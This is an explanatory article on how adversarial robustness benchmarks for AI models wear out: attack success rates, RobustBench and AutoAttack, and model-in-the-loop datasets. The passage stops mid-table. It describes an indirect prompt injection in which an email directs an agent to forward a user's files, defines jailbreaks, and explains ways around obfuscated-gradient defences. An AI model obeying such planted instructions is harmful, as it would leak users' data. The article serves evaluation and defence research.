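# Reusable benchmarks of adversarial robustness: how attack collections and leaderboards outlast the systems they were built on

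## What a robustness benchmark measures and why it wears out

An adversarial attack on an AI system is an input designed to make the system fail. Robustness is the system's ability to behave as intended when given such inputs. An adversarial robustness benchmark is a standard test of that ability, in which testers run a set of attacks on a system and count how many succeed. Many of these benchmarks now test large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safety testing for LLMs, lists robustness alongside toxicity, bias and truthfulness among the properties tested. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues note in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) that scores on safety benchmarks are used in leaderboards, release decisions and marketing.

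Most robustness benchmarks begin with attacks on particular systems. The target system is the model attackers first wrote their attacks against, together with any defences and tools around it. Its developer often replaces it within a year or two, but other researchers can still run the attacks on newer systems. The results become harder to interpret over time, partly because of how people selected the attacks and partly for simple statistical reasons.

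### Two examples of an attack

Much of the early work on neural networks concerned image classifiers, programs that assign a label to a picture. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a cat. An attacker with access to the classifier's internals can calculate, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it slightly would push the output towards a wrong label, and then shift every pixel a little in that direction. A person still sees the same cat, but the classifier may now return "bus" with high confidence.

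Attacks on LLMs use text. Suppose a user asks an AI agent (an LLM connected to tools such as a mailbox or a browser) to summarise the day's emails, and one email from a stranger contains instructions to forward the user's files to an outside address. The attack succeeds if the agent forwards them. This is a prompt injection, meaning text that makes a model disobey its developer or user. It is indirect because the attacker hid the text in data that the model reads. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls such cases agent hijacking. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces them to an old problem in computer security, the lack of a clear boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted data, which the agent receives as one input. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the attacker is the user, who words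 a request so that the model answers something it should refuse.

### The parts that researchers can save

A benchmark has five parts, and its builders may keep some and lose others.

The scenario is the setting and the attacker's goal. In AgentDojo, an open-source test environment from ETH Zurich, each scenario pairs a legitimate user task with a malicious injection task, inside simulated tools for office work, travel, messaging or banking. In a jailbreak test the scenario may be just a request that is meant to be harmful, and some of these requests are not. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large jailbreak study. Of the ten on political activities, they found that one clearly broke OpenAI's usage policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. The jailbreak study still counted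 answers to those two as successful attacks.

Attack inputs are the exact texts or images used to attack a system. A stored collection of them is an attack corpus, even if no one recorded which inputs succeeded or against which systems. It serves as a seeded corpus if later testers draw their starting attacks from it, either to replay unchanged or to develop into new ones.

The attack procedure is the program, or the set of instructions for human attackers, that produces the inputs. Static attacks exist before anyone knows which system will face them, while an attacker designs or adjusts adaptive attacks against the particular system under test. A corpus of inputs supplies static attacks, but a tester with the saved procedure can make new attacks for each system.

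The judge is the program, model or person that decides whether an attack succeeded. Judges range from a simple search for refusal phrases to a second LLM that reads the answer.

Finally, a benchmark includes a record of which attack succeeded on which system, under which settings and after how many tries. Researchers often neglect this record. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies frequently define their success rates ambiguously and omit the calculation from the published code. They also found that readers can seldom fix this later unless the experimenters logged their data in great detail.

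### What it means for the original system to be gone

A benchmark wears out most plainly when the model it was built on is retired. Tensor Trust, a study of prompt injection built around an online game, used gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's public list of retired products, the company announced on 6 November 2023 that it would retire this version, and shut it down on 13 September 2024. Since then researchers have been unable to rerun the game's attacks on it through the ordinary service. The replacement that OpenAI recommended is due to be shut down on 23 October 2026. The GPT-5 version dated August 2025 is due to last about sixteen months, until 11 December 2026, and OpenAI warns that preview models may get as little as two weeks' notice. Models with published weights are an exception, since anyone who kept a copy can still run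 them.

A system can also disappear while its name stays the same, if the provider retrains the model or puts a filter in front of it. Outsiders may have no way of knowing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to detect such changes by collecting answers again from 16 hosted models, on 500 test items each, and comparing them with answers they had collected earlier. They had to allow for some differences because a hosted model does not exactly reproduce its own earlier answers. For the same reason, an old attack that fails on replay is weak evidence that anyone changed the model.

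Attacks on agents depend on the agent's environment as much as on the model. An attacker may have written an injection for one field of one web page, and it stops working if a redesign removes that field. Test software also needs maintenance and can be withdrawn. CAISI had to fix various bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios when it extended the environment for its own tests. OpenAI lists a shutdown date of 30 November 2026 for Evals, its hosted platform for running tests on models.

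Stored attacks can still be useful because an attack may transfer, meaning it succeeds on a system other than the one it was written against. The tester then has to work out what they can infer from the number of such successes.

### Attack success rate

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. Many attackers can try more than once, so researchers also report ASR at k: the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a single scenario there is a simple formula. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and let the attempts be independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

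ASR at k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1% and 392 attempts, this comes to 98%. The figure of 392 comes from a study that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. The study reported an ASR of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival method, both on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, but its own method had 392 tries at each request and the rival method had one. To see how much repetition alone can do, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each and with the randomness of the answers turned up. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests, whereas an earlier study had measured 31% from a single try.

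The formula applies to one scenario at a time and gives wrong results when p is an average over many. CAISI tried five injection tasks on an agent and measured an average ASR of 57%. After 25 attempts at each task, the average had risen to 80%, whereas putting p = 57% into the formula gives practically 100%. The measured figure was lower because some tasks succeeded most of the time and others so rarely that 25 attempts added little. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same pattern in data on 159 harmful requests. For each request, the probability that every attempt would fail fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average of that probability over all requests fell much more slowly, because a few requests had tiny values of p.

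A ranking at one attempt may therefore not hold at fifteen. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), Feng, Liu and colleagues compared two attack methods on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. The method with the lower ASR at 1 had overtaken the other by 15 attempts. An ASR is hard to use without knowing both the number of attempts, k, and the judge. If the true ASR is α, and the judge recognises a share t of real successes and wrongly counts a share f of failures as successes, the measured ASR will on average be tα + f(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that are equally vulnerable, at α = 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured ASR can still be 60% for one system (t = 90%, f = 30%) and 46% for the other (t = 76%, f = 16%).

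### Ten attacks and five models

Selection distorts scores even if the judge is perfect. Suppose attackers work on model A until they have ten attacks that succeed, and save those ten. Other researchers then run the set on models B and C. All ten attacks succeed on A, six succeed on B and two succeed on C.

A's score of 100% doesn't measure how robust A is. The attackers kept only the attacks that succeeded on A, so any model in that role would have scored 100%. If they needed 200 attempts to find the ten, A's ASR over all attempts was 5%, and B's might well have been higher on the same 200. Fewer than ten could even succeed in a second run on A, because an LLM's answers vary and the selection favoured attacks that happened to work the first time.

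Nobody looked at B or C when choosing the attacks, so neither model has a built-in handicap and their scores can be compared. But ten attacks are very few. Even if the two attacks that succeeded on C also succeeded on B, only four attacks separate the models. If the models were equally robust, all four would still favor the same model one time in eight, just as four tosses of a fair coin would all land on the same side.

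The comparison also assumes that B and C are equally similar to A, the reference model used to decide which attacks enter the benchmark. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this kind of selection on ordinary test questions about language by removing those that were easy for a reference model, using 18 reference models in turn. Strong reference models produced harder tests for nearly every model, but the scores of models built on the same base as the reference model fell much more than the rest, and the ranking of the other models changed with the choice of reference model. On one set of questions, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with a strong reference model, none scored above 45%, and the scores were so close that a few questions could change the ranking.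 If B is closely related to A, its six failures may therefore be due more to that relationship than to B being less robust.

Two newer models, D and E, both score zero. The set still separates B from C, but it cannot rank D against E. A benchmark is saturated when nearly all the systems of interest score close to 0% or close to 100%, so that it no longer separates them. D and E may be much stronger than the older models, but their zeros could also come from contamination, where the ten attacks or close copies enter a model's training data, or from gaming, where a developer improves the score without improving robustness to the same degree.

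Fonseca Rivera and colleagues quantified the loss by applying item response theory, a method from educational testing, to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. They calculate the information that a test item gives about a model as a²P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of passing the item and a measures how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. An item gives 0.25a² at P = 50% but only about 0.01a² at P = 99%, so it takes about 25 items at 99% to match one at 50%. Whole benchmarks can become this uninformative. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) screened 56 benchmarks for a comparison of model rankings and excluded four because they lacked the headroom to separate the models.

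The choice of reference model affects how soon a benchmark wears out. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported that attacks found on the more robust models were particularly likely to transfer to weaker ones, but not the other way around. A set of attacks collected on a weak model is therefore likely to stop working early.

### How much a zero can prove

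Zero successes in ten attempts does not mean an ASR of zero. The largest true ASR that remains plausible follows from the same reasoning as ASR at k. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with chance p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the p at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With n = 210, the bound is 1.4%. Even a 1.4% chance per attempt would let an attacker with 100 independent attempts succeed at least once about three times in four. For the ten attacks on D and E, the approximation is rough. The exact equation gives a bound of 26%, so one of the two models could be highly robust while the other fails a fifth of the time.

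This bound assumes that the attacks are independent. Suppose that the 210 attacks are ten ideas, each in 21 wordings. If all wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the tester has made only ten observations, and the bound goes back up to 26%. Partial similarity raises the bound by less. Survey statisticians account for it by dividing the sample size n by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of items in each group and r is the correlation within groups. With m = 21 and r = 0.5, the 210 attacks count as about 19, and the bound is roughly 16%. Large attack corpora often contain many near-copies, because attackers reuse what works, so the size of a corpus can be a poor guide to how much evidence of robustness it provides when no attacks succeed.

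The bound also covers only the kinds of attack in the set. CAISI measured an attack success rate of 11% against one agent with the strongest stock attack and 81% with a new attack written for that agent's model.

### Exportable, realistic and differential

To outlast the system it was built on, a benchmark has to be exportable, realistic, and differential. Testers can run an exportable benchmark on a new system without access to the original. A realistic benchmark uses attacks and settings that resemble what deployed systems face. A differential benchmark produces scores that reliably separate more robust systems from less robust ones.

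These demands can conflict. For example, a test of email assistants might grow out of attacks on one commercial product. The most realistic version would run inside the product, with its spam filter and a step where the user confirms each outgoing message. Other developers could not use this version, because the product belongs to one company and keeps changing. It may also fail to be differential, because if the filter stops nearly every hostile email, every model behind it will score close to zero.

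A tester can instead copy the mailbox into a simulation and leave out the filter and the confirmation step. The tester can then run any model, and the scores will probably spread out. But the scores now reflect how models handle emails that would seldom have reached them in the product. Keeping only the attacks that succeed against some models and fail against others would widen the spread further, but it would also make the set less like what real attackers send. A developer choosing between two models should probably prefer the simulation, while a customer who wants to know the risk of switching the assistant on needs a test of the live product.

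## RobustBench: saving the attack procedure instead of the attacks

Researchers in Tübingen, Lausanne and Princeton set up RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, in 2020. They keep a program that makes new attack images for each classifier, rather than a collection of attack images. They also keep copies of many of the classifiers. They chose this design after several years in which defences passed their developers' tests and then failed against better attacks.

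### Defences that hid the gradient

An attacker normally alters the cat photograph described earlier in many small steps, recalculating the gradient (how each pixel affects the classifier's error) after each one. A developer can stop this attack by making the classifier hard to fool or by making the gradient useless. In the second case, an attacker who finds another way to search can still fool the classifier easily.

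Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for this problem in nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The developers claimed that all nine defences resisted white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's design and weights. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the three researchers' term for gradients that a defence's design makes useless.

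They found three ways in which this happens, and a way around each:

- Some defences process the picture with a step that has no usable gradient, such as rounding the pixel values. The attacker can run this step as normal but calculate the gradient as if it were absent, which works because the step hardly changes the picture.
- Some change the picture or the network at random, so a gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many runs.
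- Some pass the picture through a long loop of repeated computations, in which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. The attacker can often restate the problem in other variables and avoid the loop.

With these methods, Athalye and colleagues cut the accuracy of six of the seven defences, taken on their own, to 9% or less, while the seventh kept 55%. The stronger of the two defences with intact gradients kept 47%. It was a form of adversarial training by Madry and colleagues, in which developers attack the model throughout training and teach it to label the attacked pictures correctly.

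Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that developers tested almost no new defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen recent defences from the main conferences and circumvented every one using only well-known techniques. A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without working out how to change it for the new one, which meant the attack was no longer adaptive in any useful sense.

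### Robust accuracy

RobustBench's most popular test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, birds and airplanes. The attacker may change every colour value in a picture by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Write x for a picture, y for its correct label, f for the classifier and δ for the attacker's change. Then

robust accuracy = share of test pictures for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ with max |δⱼ| ≤ 8/255,

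where δⱼ is the change to one colour value. Since δ = 0 is allowed, a picture that the classifier gets wrong without any attack also counts against it. Robust accuracy can therefore never exceed clean accuracy, the share of unattacked pictures that the classifier labels correctly.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so testers can't try every permitted combination of changes. Instead, they search for a harmful δ. If one exists but they find none, they wrongly count the picture as robust. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) points out that the measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and that a weak attack makes a model look better than it is.

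### How AutoAttack works

RobustBench searches for adversarial images with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They started from projected gradient descent (PGD), the most popular attack of the time. PGD moves the picture a fixed distance in the direction that increases the classifier's error, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. The tester has to choose the distance, and a poor choice can make the attack fail.

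The first component, Auto-PGD, adjusts this distance automatically. It starts with steps of twice the budget to explore widely, then checks its progress at set checkpoints. With 100 iterations, the first three come after iterations 22, 41 and 57. At each checkpoint, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the error, or if it kept the step size at the last checkpoint and the best result has not improved since. After each halving, the search restarts from the best picture found so far.

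The second component is also Auto-PGD, but with a different measure of error. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If the classifier is extremely confident, p is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. A developer can cause this, even by accident, by multiplying the classifier's raw scores by a large constant, which changes none of its decisions. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio:

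DLR = −(z_y − highest other score) / (z₁ − z₃).

Here z_y is the raw score of the correct label, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. If every score is multiplied by the same constant, the constant cancels in the fraction. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets one wrong label at a time, and on CIFAR-10 it tries all nine.

The third component, FAB, searches for the smallest change that moves a picture into another class. It also uses gradients, but differently, and can succeed on some models where the ordinary gradient is misleading. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and uses only the classifier's output scores, not gradients, with up to 5,000 queries per picture.

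Croce and Hein fixed all the settings in advance and used them for every deterministic classifier. AutoAttack runs the four attacks in order, each only on the pictures that survived the earlier ones. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

Four of the defences that Croce and Hein tested show why this rule matters: the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, a later variant called bilateral adversarial training, a 2020 defence by Pang and colleagues, and k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test pictures still classified correctly.

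| Defence | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Developers' own figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 | 58.6 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

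A tester who used only the first attack would have ranked Pang and colleagues' model far above the others, but the next two attacks defeat it on every picture. FAB achieves nothing against k-winners-take-all, and Square Attack is the strongest attack against it. For bilateral adversarial training, accuracy under all the attacks combined is lower than under any single attack, because different attacks succeed on different pictures.

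Madry and colleagues' model classifies 87.14% of pictures correctly before AutoAttack and 44.04% afterwards, so the attack's success rate is about 49% on the pictures the model originally classified correctly.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, and for the other the difference was 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight of those.

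### What RobustBench admits and what it keeps

AutoAttack works less well on defences that disrupt its search, and RobustBench excludes three kinds. To be included, a classifier must have gradients that are generally non-zero, always give the same output for the same picture, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. These exclusions closely match the three types of obfuscated gradient described in 2018.

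Croce and colleagues give a practical reason for each rule. Zero gradients force the tester to use weaker methods. A random classifier makes the gradient noisy, and it is unclear what robust accuracy means when the classifier can get the same picture right in one run and wrong in the next. Calculating a gradient through an optimisation loop is difficult or takes a great deal of computation. They accept that the rules may bias the leaderboard, since randomness can sometimes improve robustness. They say they will relax the rules once someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded defences, but until then a developer with a good randomised defence gets no score.

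Developers must also describe their method in a public paper and send the model's weights to the maintainers, who run AutoAttack themselves. The maintainers can temporarily list a model without its weights, but they mark the result as unverified and may remove it later. With permission, they put the weights in a public collection called the Model Zoo, which held more than 80 models by 2021. Anyone can load one of these models with two lines of code.

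This collection keeps old target systems available, so someone who invents a better attack can run it on classifiers from years ago and correct their scores, which outsiders can't do with a withdrawn commercial model. *Auto-ART* (2026), which presents a tool for automated robustness testing, still used ten models from the leaderboard, including one from 2020. Stored weights need some upkeep, though. The RobustBench package page recommends the newest version of the software and warns that automatic downloads may not work in the stable version.

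Some models pass AutoAttack and later fall to an adaptive attack, so the leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found, next to the AutoAttack figure. Square Attack did much better against the k-winners-take-all defence than the three gradient-based attacks, which was suspicious because gradient-based attacks have more information and should do at least as well. Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack again from 30 random starting points instead of one, and robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. Because of this case, the maintainers added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient-based attacks achieved.

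### The leaderboard from 2020 to 2026

In a copy of the RobustBench leaderboard from late 2020, the defences' robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from below 2% for the four weakest to 65.87% for the best. Madry and colleagues' model from 2018 had 44.04%. A classifier with no defence scored 94.78% on clean images and 0.00% under attack.

The top score has risen more slowly since then. It was 66.56% in 2021, a model from 2023 reached 70.69%, and the current leader, from 2024, has 75.28%. The top score rose by about 22 points between the 2018 model and late 2020, but by only about 9 points over the next four years.

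The leaderboard now seems to be largely inactive. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, recorded no change to the project's code between 31 March and the end of August 2025. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 models on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard in July 2026, the newest from 2024. The best model is still almost 25 points short of a perfect score, so saturation doesn't explain the inactivity. The best robust accuracy is even lower on two of the other leaderboards, at 44.78% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 62.12% on ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a budget of only 4/255.

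The scores are also still precise enough to be useful. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test pictures, so a score near 70% has a margin of error of about ±0.9 points. The 4.6-point gap between the 2023 and 2024 leaders is well outside that margin. Smaller gaps, such as the 0.7 points between the two best models of 2021, are weaker evidence of a real difference, although testing every model on the same pictures makes comparisons somewhat more precise than the margin implies.

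Robust accuracy doesn't measure how much a defence lowers accuracy in ordinary use. The 2024 leader labels 93.6% of clean pictures correctly and the best ordinary classifier labels 99.5%, so the leader makes about 13 times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking it. Some of that difference comes from using a different type of network. Among the 41 models that Bunzel could compare with an undefended network of the same design, the defence lowered clean accuracy by about 8 points on average.

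A perfect score may be impossible because some permitted changes may alter what a picture shows, which the definition of robust accuracy assumes never happens. RobustBench took its budgets from earlier research, which had chosen them with this in mind, but CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and a blurry cat may not need much alteration before people see a dog. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) combined a human evaluation with an analysis of how robustness grows with scale. If, say, 5% of the test pictures could be changed so that people saw a different object, a classifier that always agreed with people would score 95%, and developers could only get a higher score by training it to disagree with them.

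### Can a fixed procedure replace an adaptive attacker?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their thirteen cases that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. No single strategy would have worked on all the defences. For each defence, they read the paper and code, guessed where it was weak, designed an attack, and revised the attack when it failed. If they are right, AutoAttack will miss weaknesses that a determined person would find.

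RobustBench's maintainers largely agree. Their website describes adaptive evaluations as very time-consuming and impossible to standardise. They reply that a standard attack can still be accurate if the benchmark excludes the defences that are hardest to test. They add that the result is only an upper bound, which anyone with a better attack can lower.

This is a good answer to the charge that AutoAttack overstates robustness, but it creates a problem for the ranking. A low upper bound proves that a model is weak, but a model with a high upper bound may also be weak. The bounds therefore rank two models correctly only if neither bound is much too high.

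Most of the available evidence suggests that the bounds are close for models with adversarial training. The developers of the three best models of 2021 had tested them with a further attack, which lowered the scores by 0.01 to 0.06 points. For one model on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the developers also had a mathematical proof of a lower bound on robust accuracy, 93.32%. AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so the true value lies between those two figures. Such proofs usually give much looser bounds, so few models allow this comparison.

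The k-winners-take-all defence is the main counterexample. It satisfied all three entry rules, but its score was wrong by at least 11 points. Correcting the score to 7.40% would not have changed its rank on the 2020 leaderboard, because the models directly above and below it scored 29.35% and 1.35%. An error of that size near the top would reorder most of the leading models.

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program meant to automate more of the work by assembling its own combination of attacks, with AutoAttack's components among the building blocks. It can find better combinations than a person would choose by hand, but it still selects from known attacks. Tramèr and colleagues also used known tools for the final steps against the thirteen defences, but they added an understanding of each defence, which neither AutoAttack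 nor the newer program supplies.

### What the method gains and gives up

AutoAttack makes new attacks for every model, so there is no fixed set of attack images that could leak into training data. It also avoids the reference-model problem, because no classifier is tested on attacks selected for fooling a closely related model.

Croce and colleagues found that attack images made for robust classifiers transfer poorly to ordinary ones. A stored set of images made by attacking the best classifiers of 2020 could therefore have given a fairly good score to a classifier with no defence, even though its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is zero. CAISI reported the reverse pattern for AI agents, where attacks on the more robust models were the most likely to transfer.

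The test images and the attack program are still public, however, so a developer can run AutoAttack repeatedly and adjust a defence until the attacks fail. The maintainers encourage outside attacks partly for this reason, but that protection weakens if researchers lose interest in the leaderboard.

The method also needs access to the model's internals, because three of the four attacks use gradients. If a company only lets outsiders see its model's output scores, they can run only Square Attack. In the table above, Square Attack alone would have put robust accuracy at 35.82% instead of zero for the model of Pang and colleagues, and at 53.10% instead of 44.04% for the model of Madry and colleagues.

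RobustBench's greatest weakness is that its attacker is unrealistic. This attacker knows every weight in the model but never changes a colour value by more than 8 steps. Real attackers will often know much less, and they have no reason to keep to the limit. They can rotate a picture, shift its colours or cover part of it with a sticker. Athalye and colleagues noted that adversarial training against one kind of change gives only limited protection against others. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment.

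The narrow limit also makes the scores comparable, because it is the same for every model and a program can check whether an attack stayed within it. Text has no obvious equivalent of 8/255, so researchers who save a search procedure for jailbreaks have to limit the attacker in some other way, such as by capping the number of attempts.

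## Adversarial NLI and Beat the AI: do questions written to fool one model test its successors?

Another way to limit an attacker who works with text is to have other people check each item. If several readers agree on the right answer and the model gives a different one, the model is probably wrong. Two groups used this rule around 2019 to build large test sets for language models, and they saved the texts themselves as well as a way of making new ones. The items are ordinary reading questions, not jailbreaks or prompt injections, but they are an early test of whether stored attacks outlast their target, because the writers aimed them at particular models and other researchers later ran them on newer ones.

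### How collection with a model in the loop works

A person writes an item and the target model answers it at once. If the model is right, the writer tries again. If the model is wrong, other people check the item, and the builders keep it only if the checkers agree with the writer's answer. The writer sees how the model responds to each attempt and can gradually find a weakness.

The check becomes more important as models improve. Suppose writers produce 1,000 items and mislabel 20 of them. A model that is right on 90% of the other 980 fails 98 of them and seems to fail nearly all of the 20. Without a check, about 17% of the saved items would be faulty. If the model is right 98% of the time, its real failures drop to about 20, and half of the saved items would be faulty. Phang and colleagues saw a related pattern when they used models to filter existing questions. The stronger the model,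 the less the original annotators had agreed about the questions that remained. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether those questions were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled.

### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

In natural language inference (NLI), a reader decides whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given a passage. Random guessing scores 33%. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowdworkers a passage and one of the three labels, and asked for a statement that fit the label but fooled the model. Writers had five tries per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds. Two people checked each item that fooled the model, and a third broke ties. An expert reviewed 500 items per round and judged 3% to 4% of them ambiguous or debatable.

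The researchers replaced the target after the first round and strengthened it again after the second:

- Round 1 used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Nie and colleagues trained it on SNLI and MNLI, two large NLI datasets that people had written without a model in the loop.
- Round 2 used several copies of RoBERTa, Facebook's stronger successor to BERT, which differed only in their random starting point. Their training data included round 1, and the software picked one copy at random for each attempt.
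- Round 3 used RoBERTa copies that had also trained on round 2. It added passages from news, fiction and court transcripts to the Wikipedia passages of the earlier rounds.

Writers found the later targets harder to fool. Confirmed errors fell from 18% of all items in round 1 to 8% in round 2 and 9% in round 3; on round 3's Wikipedia passages alone, the rate was 7%. The table gives percentage accuracy on each round's test items. XLNet, a contemporary model with a different design, was never a target.

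| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI and MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI and MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| BERT | Older datasets and all three rounds | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| XLNet | Older datasets and all three rounds | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa | Older datasets and all three rounds | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

BERT, in the first row, scores zero because the round 1 items were selected for fooling it. RoBERTa, trained on the same data, failed about half of these items, so many of them also worked against the next model.

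The order reverses in rounds 2 and 3. The RoBERTa in the second row was not a target, but it shares a base model with the copies that were. It scored below BERT and below random guessing on both rounds, although it was clearly better than BERT on MNLI (90.8% against 86.7%). The difference in round 2 could be chance, since there were only 1,000 test items, but the 6.7-point difference in round 3 is too large for that. A model can score below random guessing here because the writers collected items the target got wrong, and the model makes the same mistakes.

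Training on all three rounds raised RoBERTa's scores by 22 to 26 points, but a RoBERTa that Nie and colleagues trained on the statements without the passages scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, within three points of the full model. Most of the full model's above-chance performance on those rounds could therefore have come from habits in how people word true and false statements. The researchers concluded that the items were too hard for the models of the time to do better.

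### Beat the AI: three targets and three test sets

In Adversarial NLI, the passages and training data changed along with the target. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) made a cleaner comparison by using the same task and pool of passages for three targets of different strength. They collected 12,000 questions against each target and set aside 1,000 from each set for testing.

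The task came from SQuAD, a popular set of questions on Wikipedia passages in which the answer is always a stretch of the passage. A crowdworker wrote a question and highlighted the answer, and the model then gave its own. The researchers scored the overlap with F1, which combines the share of the model's words that are in the human answer (precision, P) and the share of the human answer's words that the model found (recall, R):

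F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the human answer is "New York" and the model's is "New York City", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 80%. An F1 above 40% counted as a win for the model, and the writer had to try again.

The weakest of the three target models was BiDAF, a 2017 model that predates the switch to large pretrained models. The other two were BERT and RoBERTa. Writers fooled BiDAF in 59% of attempts, BERT in 47% and RoBERTa in 44%. Three other people then tried each question in the validation and test sets, and the researchers discarded the question if none of the three gave the writer's answer.

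"Beat the AI" also tested how much of the difficulty was specific to one trained copy of a model, by retraining each target on the same data from a different random start. The original targets had answered none of the test questions written against them exactly right, but the new copies of BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa averaged 12%, 19% and 16%. Some of the questions had therefore fooled the original models only because of chance differences in training.

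The next table shows F1 in percent for models trained only on SQuAD, averaged over ten training runs. The last row gives the score of a person who did not write the question.

| Answered by | SQuAD | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 70.1 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| BERT | 86.9 | 60.5 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
| RoBERTa | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
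| Person | – | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

The questions written against BiDAF target neither BERT nor RoBERTa, and RoBERTa leads BERT on them by 3.8 points. Its lead grows to 7.6 points on the questions written against BERT, but it trails by 2.2 on those written against RoBERTa. The 2.2-point gap is small for 1,000 questions, but the swing of almost ten points between those two sets is not. After both models had trained on all the collected data, BERT was still slightly ahead on the questions written against RoBERTa, at 54.2% to 52.7%. BiDAF came last on every set by about ten points or more, so large differences in ability were visible whichever model the questions targeted.

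Question sets stayed useful longer when they were written against stronger models. After training on all the data, RoBERTa scored 74.1% on the questions written against BiDAF, close to the human 78.5%. That set therefore left models little room to improve in the year it appeared, and Bartolo and colleagues warned that sets collected with weak models risk becoming outdated. On the questions written against RoBERTa, the best model still scored almost 20 points below people. This fits CAISI's finding about which attacks on AI agents transfer.

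### Why selecting against one model distorts a ranking

To see how the bias arises, suppose writers produce 100 valid questions. The target, model A, answers 80 correctly, and the builders save the 20 it fails. Four other models are then tested on those 20.

| Model | Correct out of all 100 | Failures shared with A | Score on the saved 20 |
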